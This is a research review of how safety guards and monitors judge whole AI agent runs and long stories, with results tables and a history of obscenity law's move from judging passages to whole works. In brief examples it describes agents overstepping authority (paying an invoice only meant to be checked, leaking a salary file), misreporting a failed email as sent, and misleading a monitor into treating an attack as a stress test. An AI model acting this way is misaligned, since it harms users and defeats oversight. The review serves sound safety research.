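Most benchmarks can't show how often unsafe runs lack an unsafe step, because their definitions or methods of construction rule such runs out. In *AgentDoG* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls a run unsafe if at least one of its steps is. If $u_i$ is 1 when step $i$ is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, a run of $n$ steps gets the label

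$$y = \max(u_1, \dots, u_n)$$

This uses the worst-piece rule to define what is unsafe, not just to detect it. The definition makes sense for catching an agent that does something dangerous halfway through and then ends with a harmless message. It seems to exclude the refund run, but that depends on whether the judge can consider earlier steps when assessing each one.

One of the laboratory's own examples can't be judged without the earlier steps. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact search returns three people with that name, and the agent picks a co-worker without asking. The transfer is harmless in itself, and only the search results show that the agent was guessing. If earlier steps count in this way, the sixth refund can be an unsafe step too.

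The way the runs were built is a stronger restriction. To make an unsafe run, a planning model first chooses exactly where the risk enters, and other models then write the run around that point. The laboratory used this process for its training data and for ATBench, a test set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs that average about nine turns.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, go further and discard any plan for an unsafe run that doesn't have exactly one designated unsafe step. This rule would presumably exclude an unsafe run of thirty refunds that all look equally harmless. The rule is a sensible way to teach a guard where to stop, but a guard's success on such data can't show that every unsafe run contains a step where it should be stopped.

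Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, allow a run to contain several risky steps. They study agents that go wrong without any attacker, using 596 runs that average 24 steps. They made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three failures into a safe run. In one example, an agent looks up a hotel's address, gets an error, and gives the user an address anyway, in a reply that looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the error.

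In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) label only the complete run, because the danger of an action may depend on which files the agent opened earlier or what it sent afterwards. A run can therefore be labelled unsafe even if none of its steps is unsafe on its own, but the labels don't show how often this happens.

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, defines harm as "sequentially contextual" if a monitor can identify it only by analysing several instructions or actions together. On 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment, language models were up to 86% accurate at judging whether the intention behind a sequence was malicious. They were much more accurate when they could read a direct statement of the harmful aim, and much less accurate when the sequence included unrelated harmless steps. Neither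 simple changes to the monitors' instructions nor a vote among several monitors reliably helped, and more capable models were not always better monitors. The models tested are now old, but the effect of unrelated steps is a reason to give a monitor a short record of relevant facts instead of an ever longer log.

### Spotting the run and finding the step

If unsafe runs usually contain an unsafe step, a good judge should be able to point to it. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, people could usually identify the step, but models often could not. The table compares people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at spotting unsafe runs. Scores are versions of F1, from 0 to 100.

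| Task | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 91.0 | 80.3 |
| Find the risky steps | 89.6 | 58.2 |
| Find them and name the type of failure | 73.2 | 36.1 |

The model scored low even though an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. These scores don't suggest that the harm was spread over the whole run, because people found the unsafe steps almost as well as they spotted unsafe runs. A yes-or-no answer is also easier to guess than which of 24 steps went wrong.

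The Shanghai laboratory's guard, AgentDoG, shows a similar gap on ATBench. Its smallest version classified 92.8% of runs correctly, but a companion model trained to explain unsafe runs picked the correct failure type, out of 14, only 32.4% of the time. The companion model identified the source of the risk correctly 82.0% of the time. A company that wants to repair an agent needs to know both the failure type and the source of the risk.

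The high score on complete runs also depended on the test. ATBench came from the same kind of pipeline as AgentDoG's training data, although with different tools. On Wang and colleagues' runs, a larger version of AgentDoG was 73.3% accurate, slightly below the 74.6% it would have scored by calling every run unsafe.

Models were also worse at recognising an unsafe step before they had seen what followed. Wang and colleagues cut each of 400 risky runs immediately after its first risky action and mixed these prefixes with 400 harmless ones. Their published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 88% of the complete unsafe runs but only about 40% of the unsafe prefixes. Part of the drop came from the model flagging less overall, since it also flagged only about 6% of harmless prefixes, compared with 24% of safe complete runs. Some complete runs also contained further failures after the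 first, which may have made them easier to catch. Even so, the result suggests that an unsafe step can be hard to recognise until its consequences appear.

### Training on complete runs

Feng and colleagues trained three guards on complete logs from OpenClaw, an agent that uses files, browsers and other software on a computer. They tested the guards on new runs based on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer use. When GPT-5.5 operated the agent, existing guards averaged 38.8% accuracy and 20% recall, while the newly trained ones averaged 82.4% accuracy and 91% recall.

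The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Judging from the published scores, about 74% of the runs in this test were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run would have been about 74% accurate. The best new guard caught 91% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 38% of the safe ones.

The existing guards received the same complete logs, so the improvement can't come from reading more of the log. Most of the existing guards had been trained to classify prompts and chatbot replies, and they missed actions that were dangerous only in context, just as the dedicated image classifiers missed hateful picture stories. The new guards were also weaker at detecting data theft and evasion of company rules, which Feng and colleagues think are more likely to depend on subtle links between steps.

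### The last chance to stop

For an agent, being right about a run matters less than intervening before the damage. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three points in each unsafe run: the signal $s$, where the risk first becomes visible; the boundary $b$, where an action first breaks the policy; and the last preventable step $h$, the latest point at which stopping still averts the harm. They always come in the order

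$$s \le b \le h$$

Suppose an agent preparing a report for a client opens a file of confidential salaries, copies it into a folder the client can access, and sends the client a link. Opening the file might be the signal, copying it breaks the policy, and sending the link is the last step that could be stopped to prevent the leak, if the client wouldn't otherwise look in the folder. A monitor that stops the agent when it opens the file may block legitimate work, since the agent might have opened it to check that nothing from it appeared in the report.

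Gu and colleagues therefore train their monitor to choose between continuing, asking for clarification and stopping. The training rewards only continuing before the signal, rewards asking more than stopping between the signal and the boundary, and rewards only stopping at the last preventable step. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores immediate danger separately from risk accumulated over earlier steps. It also has a middle option, as it can put an action on hold when the accumulated risk is high.

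The landmarks fit a single irreversible act better than a gradual loss. In the refund run, the sixth refund is the boundary, but stopping at the twentieth would still save $990. The harm accumulates $90 at a time, so there is no single last chance to prevent it.

Gu and colleagues tested guards on five benchmarks with 4,033 runs, measuring how often each guard intervened by the last preventable step and how often it left a safe run alone. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are designed to judge complete runs, while StepGuard, which Zheng and colleagues trained, and StepSafe judge each proposed action in context. The last two rows show general-purpose models.

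| Guard | Unsafe runs stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 91.8% | 41.3% |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 82.5% |

The guards for complete runs prevented the most harm, but mainly by interrupting nearly every run. They were also at a disadvantage in this test, because they had been trained on finished logs but had to judge unfinished ones, and a single flag at any step of a safe run counted as a false alarm. The comparison shows that guards for complete runs make poor streaming guards, but it doesn't show that reading a complete run is a bad way to judge it afterwards.

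Even the guard trained to time its interventions had trouble doing so. In a separate test, the smaller version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step or one step before it in 59% of unsafe runs. It intervened earlier in about 20% and too late or never in 21%. Some of the early interventions may have been false alarms that happened to occur in an unsafe run.

Zheng and colleagues found that StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on finished runs and 84.8% on single proposed actions, compared with 74.1% and 52.5% for AgentDoG. Including unfinished runs in StepGuard's training, while keeping the total number of examples the same, raised its accuracy on finished runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. Learning to identify the unsafe step apparently also makes a guard better at judging the whole run. This is some evidence that checking a run in small pieces is enough if the guard sees each piece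 with its history, but these benchmarks mostly contain runs that do have an unsafe step.

StepGuard also worked as a live safeguard. On two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, it cut the average attack success rate by 77%, while success at legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, where users themselves request harmful tasks, it lowered the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

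### Warning signs inside the guard

A guard may also detect a problem without reporting it. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) distinguishes harmful content, which a message states openly, from unsafe tool use, where an action doesn't fit the situation. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. The supplier and amount are correct, and no message sounds dangerous, but the user never authorised a payment.

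Jiao and Anderson isolated unsafe tool use by comparing pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final action. The runs differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe run. Three guards ranked the unsafe run above the safe one no more often than chance, but a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside the guards ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent didn't use, the sum's accuracy fell to near chance, so it wasn't just detecting missing text.

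They then built a detector, TACIT, that reads these internal numbers from an ordinary language model after it has processed a complete run. Like AgentDoG, TACIT treats a run as unsafe if any step is. On six benchmarks, its best version averaged a macro F1 of 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for AgentDoG, the strongest of the three guards they tested. TACIT classified a run in 40 milliseconds because it didn't have to generate any text.

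TACIT lost much of that lead when it had no training examples from the benchmark it was tested on. It averaged 65.7% in those tests, against 61.1% for AgentDoG. On TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the pairs with altered tool descriptions, it scored 48.3%, almost the same as an ordinary content guard (48.2%). Language models seem to represent some of the relationships that make an action unsafe, but a detector trained to read them on one benchmark may not recognise them on another.

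### How far the comparison with stories goes

Order matters at least as much in an agent's run as in a story. If a rule requires approval before payment, an agent that gets approval and then pays an invoice follows it, while one that takes the same two steps in reverse breaks it. Order matters in a story because it affects what readers infer, but an agent's steps affect the world directly. If an agent sends a draft to an outside platform and adds internal prices to it only afterward, sending the draft leaks nothing, whatever anyone infers from the log.

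The idea of accumulation applies even better to agent runs than to stories. A thirtieth refund adds exactly $90 to the total, whereas nobody knows how much a fiftieth story about a man who stopped taking his tablets adds to a patient's risk. A simple counter can therefore measure the accumulated harm from refunds, but not from persuasion, provided the shop knows what to count.

Framing matters much less in agent runs, because a deleted file is still gone if the agent describes it as "tidied up". It matters mainly in the agent's own account of its actions. On CUAHarm, for example, an agent's reasoning led a monitor to mistake an attack for a legitimate stress test. An agent can also misreport what happened, for instance by telling a user that an email was sent when the email program returned an error. A monitor can guard against both problems by checking the agent's account against the commands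 and their results, whereas a reader of fiction usually has no such independent record.

The comparison is weakest for resolution. In the tablets story, Martin's collapse turns apparent praise for stopping treatment into a warning. But if an agent emails the salary file to a stranger and then apologises, the stranger still has the file. *SafetyDrift* (2026) accounts for such lasting harm in its model of risk, which tracks how much data the agent has accessed, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. Once a run reaches the state "violated", it stays there whatever the agent does next.

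An agent that deletes the wrong file and then restores it from a backup may have caused no lasting harm. Under AgentDoG's definition, the run is still unsafe if the deletion was an unsafe step. That label is right for a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with other files, but it overstates the damage to the file's owner.

A guard can also prevent the harm from an irreversible action by blocking it at the last moment, an advantage it lacks with stories. By the time a streaming guard holds back the doctor's apology, the reader has already seen Martin stop his tablets and feel better. But if a guard stops the email with the salary file, nobody outside the company sees the file, however many steps the agent took to prepare it.

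## Can a judge that reads everything see the harm?

A judge that reads the tablets story to the end sees the doctor's apology, but it may still mark the story as safe. If the story is long, the judge may overlook the few sentences that matter. It may also take in every sentence but misunderstand what they mean together. Or it may have learned its standards from labels that people disagreed on.

### Losing a sentence in a long text

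*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small language models could identify the harmful sentences in long numbered lists. The sentences came mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity. The researchers varied the length of the list from 600 to 6,000 tokens (up to 30,000 for two of the models) and the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. They also varied whether the harm was explicit or implied, and whether the harmful sentences were at the beginning, middle or end of the list.

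Recall fell as the lists got longer, and it stayed lower than when the models judged the same sentences one at a time. Single-sentence recall was high partly because the models flagged too much. Llama 3, for example, caught 89% of the hate speech, but more than half of its flags were wrong. In long lists, the models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones.

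The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came early and worst when they came last. They also found explicit harm more easily than implied harm. Both results suggest that the models could miss the harm in the tablets story, which is implied and depends on the last line.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that their lists lack the coherence of natural text. This may have made the task easier, since the models had no narrative to follow. Each harmful sentence was harmful by itself, so the experiment tests whether a model can find a bad sentence in a long text, not whether it can detect harm carried by the text as a whole.

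The models in that study are now old, but newer safety classifiers have the same weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid a short harmful prompt or answer among neutral passages from Wikipedia. They tested fifteen classifiers, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. As the text grew from 256 words to 32,768, average recall fell from 73% to 23%. Recall varied widely between classifiers.

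| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard for complete answers, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Length itself was the smaller problem. When Chen and colleagues filled the text with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia, recall fell by only 18 points. The guards failed mostly because the harmful passage had become a tiny part of the text. A language model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens it has read. Suppose each harmful token attracts $r$ times as much attention as a neutral one, and harmful tokens make up a share $s$ of the text. Together they receive this share of the attention:

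$$\frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}$$

If $r$ were 20 (an invented figure), a passage filling half the text would get 95% of the attention, and one filling 0.5% would get 9%. In the six guards whose internals Chen and colleagues examined, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest texts.

Their most effective fix was to cut the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, judge each chunk alone and apply the worst-piece rule. This raised the scores of six guards by an average of 22 points across five benchmarks, so the whole-text guards had been missing harm that a local classifier handles well. Chunking can't help with a long version of the tablets story, but the method keeps the whole-text check, because it checks chunks only after the guard has judged the complete text safe.

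Another remedy, which takes less computation, leaves the text intact and sharpens the attention of the few components that best pick out harmful passages, for a gain of about 13 points. It might work better for whole stories, although in most of the tests the harm was in a single passage.

Longer inputs hurt some models but not others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that when agent logs grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved. A guard can also fail because it never receives the full text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a guard that cuts off its input after 256 tokens. In one test, this removed the question and answer the guard was supposed to check from every input longer than 1,000 tokens.

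### Working out what happened and whom to believe

A story short enough for a model to read in full can still be hard to understand. Liu and colleagues distinguish four aspects of a story: its events, the way the text presents them, the act of narrating (which includes the narrator's reliability), and the situation in which someone tells it. A harm judge may have to understand all four, and older models had trouble even with the events.

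In *Llamas Don't Understand Fiction* (2025), Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues asked two open models to list every death in 59 pieces of fan fiction about Greek myths, with the victim, the killer and the manner of death. At best, a model got 25% of the deaths entirely right. The models missed deaths far more often than they invented them, and they made more errors on longer stories. For deaths that a character reported in dialogue, the models got at most 5% right when given the full text.

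The 25% came from a model that first wrote a summary focused on deaths. The same model got 20% right from the full stories and 12% from general summaries, which left out many deaths. These results give some support to keeping a running record, provided its designers know in advance what it should contain.

One model also added a killing that wasn't in the story, apparently taking it from the myth. A harm judge could make a similar mistake with a familiar plot, for instance by assuming that a man who stops taking his heart tablets must come to harm.

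*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell when to distrust a narrator. People with degrees in English literature labelled 817 short first-person texts, including excerpts from fiction, blog posts and hotel reviews, for three signs of unreliability. The table shows the best average macro F1 among six language models for each sign.

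| Sign of unreliability | Number of labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator hedges, digresses or admits to forgetting | 2 | 63.9% |
| Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes an unreliable past self and hasn't changed | 3 | 35.8% |
| The narrator fits a type, such as a naïf or a madman | 5 | 30.8% |

If the labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 50%, 33% and 20%. They weren't, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to have done little better than chance on the sign that includes contradiction by another character. A harm judge needs to recognize that kind of contradiction in the tablets story, where the patient and his doctor disagree.

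Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can detect unreliability in Booth's sense, where the narrator's values conflict with those of the whole work. The fiction in the dataset consisted of excerpts, and no text was longer than 1,050 tokens.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on at least some tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had GPT-5 describe each story's themes, actions and outcome separately, then used a second model to measure how similar the descriptions were. Given a reference story and two others, this method agreed with human annotators about which of the two was closer to the reference 82% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

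Separating the three parts barely helped, since GPT-5 reached 81% when it compared the stories directly. But separate descriptions would be useful for matched stories. The two versions of the tablets story share a theme and most of their actions, so they would look very similar in an overall comparison, even though their outcomes are opposed. However, the test used stories of only 200 to 300 words and measured how well models judge similarity, not harm.

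Longer works remain harder. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites NoCha, an older test on which models were much less reliable when a question about a novel required evidence from the entire book.

### Turning a story into a questionnaire

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) broke down understanding a story into hundreds of small questions. They wanted to distinguish human fiction from AI fiction without relying on style, but much of their method could also apply to detecting harm.

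GPT-5.1 fills in a template for each story, with fields for ten aspects of narrative, such as the characters' motives, the chain of causes and the order of events. For a sample of 600 stories, it then compares the templates of stories written from the same prompt, one by a person and five by different AI models. It uses the differences to propose questions with fixed answers. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which left 304 questions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the full text of every story and answers them. A statistical classifier then uses the answers to predict who wrote the story.

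Several of the questions would be relevant to a harm judge, including how explicitly the story states its moral, whether the main character's choices or outside events lead to the resolution, and how much a revelation changes the meaning of earlier scenes.

The answers were fairly dependable. Over five runs, Gemini's consistency was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its agreement with people on 240 sampled answers was 0.84. Without any questions about style, the classifier distinguished human stories from AI ones with a macro F1 of 93.2%. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, much longer than those in most tests of safety classifiers. The project cost $4,400 for 61,608 stories, about seven cents each, including generating most of them.

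These results are far better than those of Graciotti and colleagues, but both the tasks and the models differ. Choosing from a list of answers is easier than finding every death in a story without help.

A harm judge could take a completed template as input, though Russell and colleagues didn't test this. For the tablets story, the template would only need to record that Martin stopped his treatment and recovered, and that his doctor admitted she was wrong.

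The list of questions would have to change. StoryScope keeps questions that distinguish human stories from AI stories, so it could drop one that matters to safety if the answer is usually the same for both. A better way to find questions about harm would be to compare harmful stories with closely matched harmless ones, like the pairs that Leng and colleagues wrote for their picture stories. One such question might be whether events reward the character who took the risk.

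The template would also need an ordinary filter beside it, because it deliberately removes the story's wording. It could reduce a working recipe for a poison to "the chemist prepares a poison" or, like a summary, lose the narrator's tone. But the template would make a verdict on a whole story easier to contest. A user could dispute a particular answer, such as the claim that Martin recovered because he stopped taking his tablets, and a reviewer could check that answer against the text.

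### What people disagree about

Even a judge that understands stories has to learn which ones count as harmful. Fan fiction writers often put trigger warnings on their work, but these are imperfect training labels. A warning about death applies to the whole work, which is sometimes as long as a book, and doesn't mark where the death occurs. A developer who copied the warning onto every passage would mislabel most of them. The warnings also depend on each writer's idea of what might upset a reader.

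In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues had people label the passages directly. They searched fan fiction for keywords related to eight warnings and took each matching sentence with the two sentences before it and the two after. Three annotators judged each of the 4,135 passages for one of the warnings. Although every passage contained a keyword, 54% received no votes for a warning, and only 9% received all three.

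Chance-corrected agreement among annotators was 0.35 overall, ranging from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. Some of the disagreement arose because some annotators were more sensitive than others. For abduction, one annotator wanted a warning on 47% of the passages, while the other two each wanted one on 20%. Reading the rest of the story might settle what a passage means, but it wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement.

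Classifiers had the most trouble with passages where people disagreed. The language models given instructions and a few examples all gave the right answer for 75% of the passages with three votes, but for only 15% of those with one.

The next table compares this agreement with the figures from the studies of narrators and story similarity. The similarity figure is calculated from the 86% raw agreement, assuming the two choices were equally likely.

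| Question | Length of text | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage need a warning? | Five sentences | 0.35 |
| Does the narrator show this sign of unreliability? | Up to 1,050 tokens | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Which of two stories is closer to a third? | 200 to 300 words each | 0.72 |

People agreed much better on the longer texts, although the researchers used slightly different measures and the annotators had different training. So judging a larger unit doesn't necessarily make agreement worse. The wording of the question probably matters more. Brei and colleagues gave their annotators detailed definitions, and Thennal D K and Hatzel asked theirs to choose between two stories, whereas Wiegmann and colleagues' annotators had to decide how much harm was enough for a warning.

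Neither of the better figures concerns harm. Leng and colleagues' annotators agreed on nearly all the picture stories they checked for hate, but the researchers had designed those stories to be hateful. For less obvious cases, it might help to show people two versions of a story and ask which is more likely to persuade a patient to stop treatment. Their answers could be used to train a detector to rank stories, though someone would still have to decide where in the ranking to start blocking.

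### What rereading costs

A judge that reads everything also takes more computing time, and how much depends on how often it starts again. Suppose a text has $n$ equal pieces. One reading at the end takes $n$ piece-readings. If a guard rereads everything so far whenever a new piece arrives, it needs

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If the judge rereads everything so far each time a chunk is added, the 3,000-word version of the tablets story, split into 20 chunks, requires 210 chunk readings instead of 20. A 500-chunk novel requires 125,250 instead of 500.

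Caching removes most of the difference. A language model can store its intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so it processes each piece only once. The total falls back to $n$ piece-readings, plus a little work for each verdict. The model still has to compare each piece with itself and every earlier one, which takes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, but a single reading at the end takes just as many. Without a cache, rereading would take $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ comparisons, or 1,540 instead of 210 for the twenty-chunk story.

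Caching saves work only if the earlier input stays the same. If a guard rewrites its summary of the conversation after every message, or drops old messages to make room, it has to process much of the input again. The cache also takes up memory for as long as the text might continue, which is a problem if a patient comes back every evening for three months. Caching doesn't shorten the reasoning that some guards write before each verdict. The reasoning guard that Na tested took about ten seconds per verdict, so twenty verdicts would take more than three minutes.

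A guard without a cache can reread less often. If it checks the story after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks and once more at the end, it reads 51 chunks, counting repeats, instead of 210. But harm that appears in the ninth chunk then goes unnoticed until the sixteenth. If the harm depends on the last line, as in Martin's story, the earlier checks add nothing, and a service that can hold the text back until it is finished needs only the final reading.

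## When the whole makes an alarming passage harmless

In the version of the tablets story where Martin collapses, the most alarming sentence is what makes the story a warning, so a filter with a low threshold would block the warning. Filters that judge passages one at a time can make the same mistake with a war novel or a memoir of abuse. How much this matters depends partly on how often people ask chatbots for stories.

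### How much fiction people ask for

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations that people had with two OpenAI models through a free website in 2023 and 2024. A language model classified 34% of them as requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The researchers checked 300 conversations by hand and found the classification reliable.

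Two percent of the people who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user reduced the share from 34% to 7.1%. The website also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test what the models would write. The share on an ordinary service could be quite different, but even 7% would be a great many stories.

The conversations came with toxicity labels based on the worst-piece rule. A conversation counts as toxic if either of two automatic classifiers flags any message in it. By this measure, 35% of the fiction conversations were toxic, compared with about 7% of the others. Many of these flags may have been correct under a strict policy, since 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit. But even if the classifiers flagged every explicit conversation, they also flagged at least 11% of the rest.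 The 11% figure is approximate because the model that identified explicit conversations missed some of them.

A filter's mistake can also affect the same person repeatedly. One user revised a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington across more than 30 conversations. A filter that flagged the murder plot could have blocked the story every time.

### Guards that react to single words

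In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes of a small, fast guard model they had built. It classified "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a crime, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. The model had probably learned to associate certain words with harm and gave too little weight to the words around them. A narrow window doesn't explain these errors, because the model reads the entire prompt at once.

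The same guard could be too lenient with fiction. It passed a request that the benchmark had labelled unsafe, for a cyberpunk novel about a rogue programmer who discovers an unknown software flaw. Zaratiana and colleagues suspect that long, elaborate narratives dilute the signs of harm.

Some of the guard's apparent mistakes were faults in the labels. The researchers examined prompts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark that the guard had supposedly missed, and every one was a personal account of an injury or self-harm, including one from a cyclist who had flipped over the handlebars. A guard adjusted to match such labels would probably flag Martin's collapse too.

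Giving a guard more grounds for blocking can also increase false alarms. When Zaratiana and colleagues let any of three checks mark a prompt as unsafe, the guard did better on two benchmarks of mostly clear-cut harmful requests, but its macro F1 on OpenAI's benchmark fell from 73.0% to 66.9%. One of the three checks looks for attempts to get around a refusal, including through fictional characters or scenarios, so a request could seem more suspicious just because it asks for fiction. But none of the false alarms listed in the paper clearly comes from a story, so they are only indirect evidence about creative writing.

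### How courts stopped judging books by their passages

English and American courts dealt with a similar problem in obscenity law. The leading English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet attacking Catholic confession. *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* (Mullin, 2018) quotes Lord Chief Justice Cockburn's test, which asked whether a publication tended "to deprave or corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences". The publisher's motive made no difference. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Attorney General explained in 1877 that a lower court had found half the pamphlet obscene, and that this was enough even though the seller wanted to expose the confessional, not to make money.

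Cockburn didn't mention isolated passages in his definition. An American court relied on that definition in *United States v. Bennett* (1879) when it ruled that a court could judge a book by its offending paragraphs alone. The name "Hicklin test" later came to cover both judging a book by isolated passages and judging it by its effect on the most susceptible reader.

The original pamphlet is an odd precedent for ignoring context, because part of its effect came from its arrangement. Its compiler translated extracts from Latin theology manuals and ordered them from least to most explicit. In Mullin's phrase, the pamphlet "edited theology into erotica". Still, many of the extracts were explicit enough to shock Victorian readers in any order.

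The change in American law began with James Joyce's novel *Ulysses*, which customs officers had seized. In *United States of America v. One Book Called "Ulysses"* (1933), Judge John Woolsey of the federal district court in New York wrote that he had read the whole novel once and the disputed passages several times. He found parts of it disgusting, but concluded that the novel as a whole was tragic and did not tend to arouse lust.

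The government appealed and lost. In *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses* (1934), the Second Circuit accepted that many long passages were obscene by any fair definition, but ruled that the proper test was the book's "dominant effect". Judge Manton dissented, arguing that the decision depended entirely on the objectionable pages. He listed 33 of them, about 4% of the book.

The U.S. Supreme Court then rejected the Hicklin test nationwide in *Roth v. United States* (1957). The new test was whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the material, taken as a whole, appealed to an unhealthy interest in sex.

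This changed both the unit of judgement and the imagined reader. As before, $h(T, r)$ is the harm that text $T$ does to reader $r$. If its passages are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the two tests measure

$$\max_i \max_r \; h(w_i, r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(T, \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reader. The Hicklin test, on the left, takes the worst passage and the most susceptible reader. The *Roth* test, on the right, takes the whole work and the average reader.

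A filter could adopt the first change without the second. The average reader is a sensible standard for a book on general sale, but a chatbot writing for one anxious patient has better information about who will read the story. The experiments with films about suicide also suggest that an average can hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

Britain made a similar change with the Obscene Publications Act 1959. Ormerod and Laird (2018) point out in *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Criminal Law* that the Act's definition of obscenity largely repeats Cockburn's wording. But the Act applies that wording to the effect of the whole article on its likely readers. If an article contains several distinct items, as a magazine does, one obscene item makes the whole article obscene. A court therefore has to decide what counts as one item before it can judge the whole. The same decision would arise in filtering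 a chatbot conversation that contained six short stories.

### Why the courts changed

Courts rejected the Hicklin test mainly because it would have banned so much good literature. The Second Circuit pointed out that the test would apply to *Hamlet*, *Romeo and Juliet* and a story in the *Odyssey*, and that confiscating such books "would destroy much that is precious in order to benefit a few". The Supreme Court rejected it because it might cover legitimate treatments of sex, which the Constitution protects.

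The Second Circuit also called the passage rule impracticable, because any court that adopted it would soon have to make exceptions. The authorities had softened the rule by choosing whom to prosecute. According to Mullin, *The Confessional Unmasked* sold openly in the streets for about three years, in tens of thousands of copies, before the conviction. An automatic filter applies the rule to every text, with no prosecutor to decide that Shakespeare should be left alone, so judging isolated passages could be harsher in software than it was in court.

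Courts could still find a work obscene after judging it as a whole. The Supreme Court upheld Samuel Roth's conviction for mailing obscene material in the same decision that rejected the Hicklin test.

### A less predictable judge

The courts reduced one kind of error, but their verdicts became harder to predict. Woolsey worried that a judge who imagines an average reader will tend to imagine someone like himself. As a check, he gave the legal definition to two friends who had read *Ulysses*, without telling them his own view or that he was consulting the other. Both agreed with him, but they were men whose literary opinions he already valued. A company could similarly ask several models for independent verdicts, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

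In a 1964 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, Justice Brennan concluded that the Court couldn't avoid judging for itself whether each condemned work was obscene. But after *Roth*, no majority of the justices could agree on a standard for obscenity. The Court overturned convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the Constitution protected the material, and it decided 31 cases this way. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Court complained that this practice had turned it into an "unreviewable board of censorship".

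*Miller* replaced the earlier tests with three conditions, and a work is obscene only if it meets all of them:

1. Taken as a whole, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex.
2. It depicts sexual conduct specifically defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The second condition makes the law more predictable, because a publisher can look up which depictions are risky. The other two protect a serious book that contains such depictions. But a token gesture isn't enough. The Court repeated an earlier remark that quoting Voltaire at the front of an otherwise obscene book would not protect it. For the same reason, a line advising readers to consult a doctor shouldn't make the harmful version of the tablets story acceptable.

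Four of the nine justices dissented. Verdicts remained somewhat unpredictable because juries could apply the standards of their own community, so the same book might be legal in one state and obscene in another.

A filter could similarly screen passages first, then have a judge read the complete text of any story the screen flags. If the screen wrongly flagged 40% of harmless stories, as in the earlier fifty-sentence example, and the judge cleared 90% of those, only 4% of harmless stories would remain blocked. But the judge would also clear some harmful stories by mistake, and it would never receive the version of the tablets story with the doctor's apology, because no sentence in that version triggers the screen.

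Obscenity law has the same gap, because under *Miller* a book that depicts none of the sexual conduct defined by state law can't be obscene, however corrupting its message. The American rulings are therefore a good precedent for excusing an alarming passage in light of the whole work, but not for condemning a story whose passages are all harmless.

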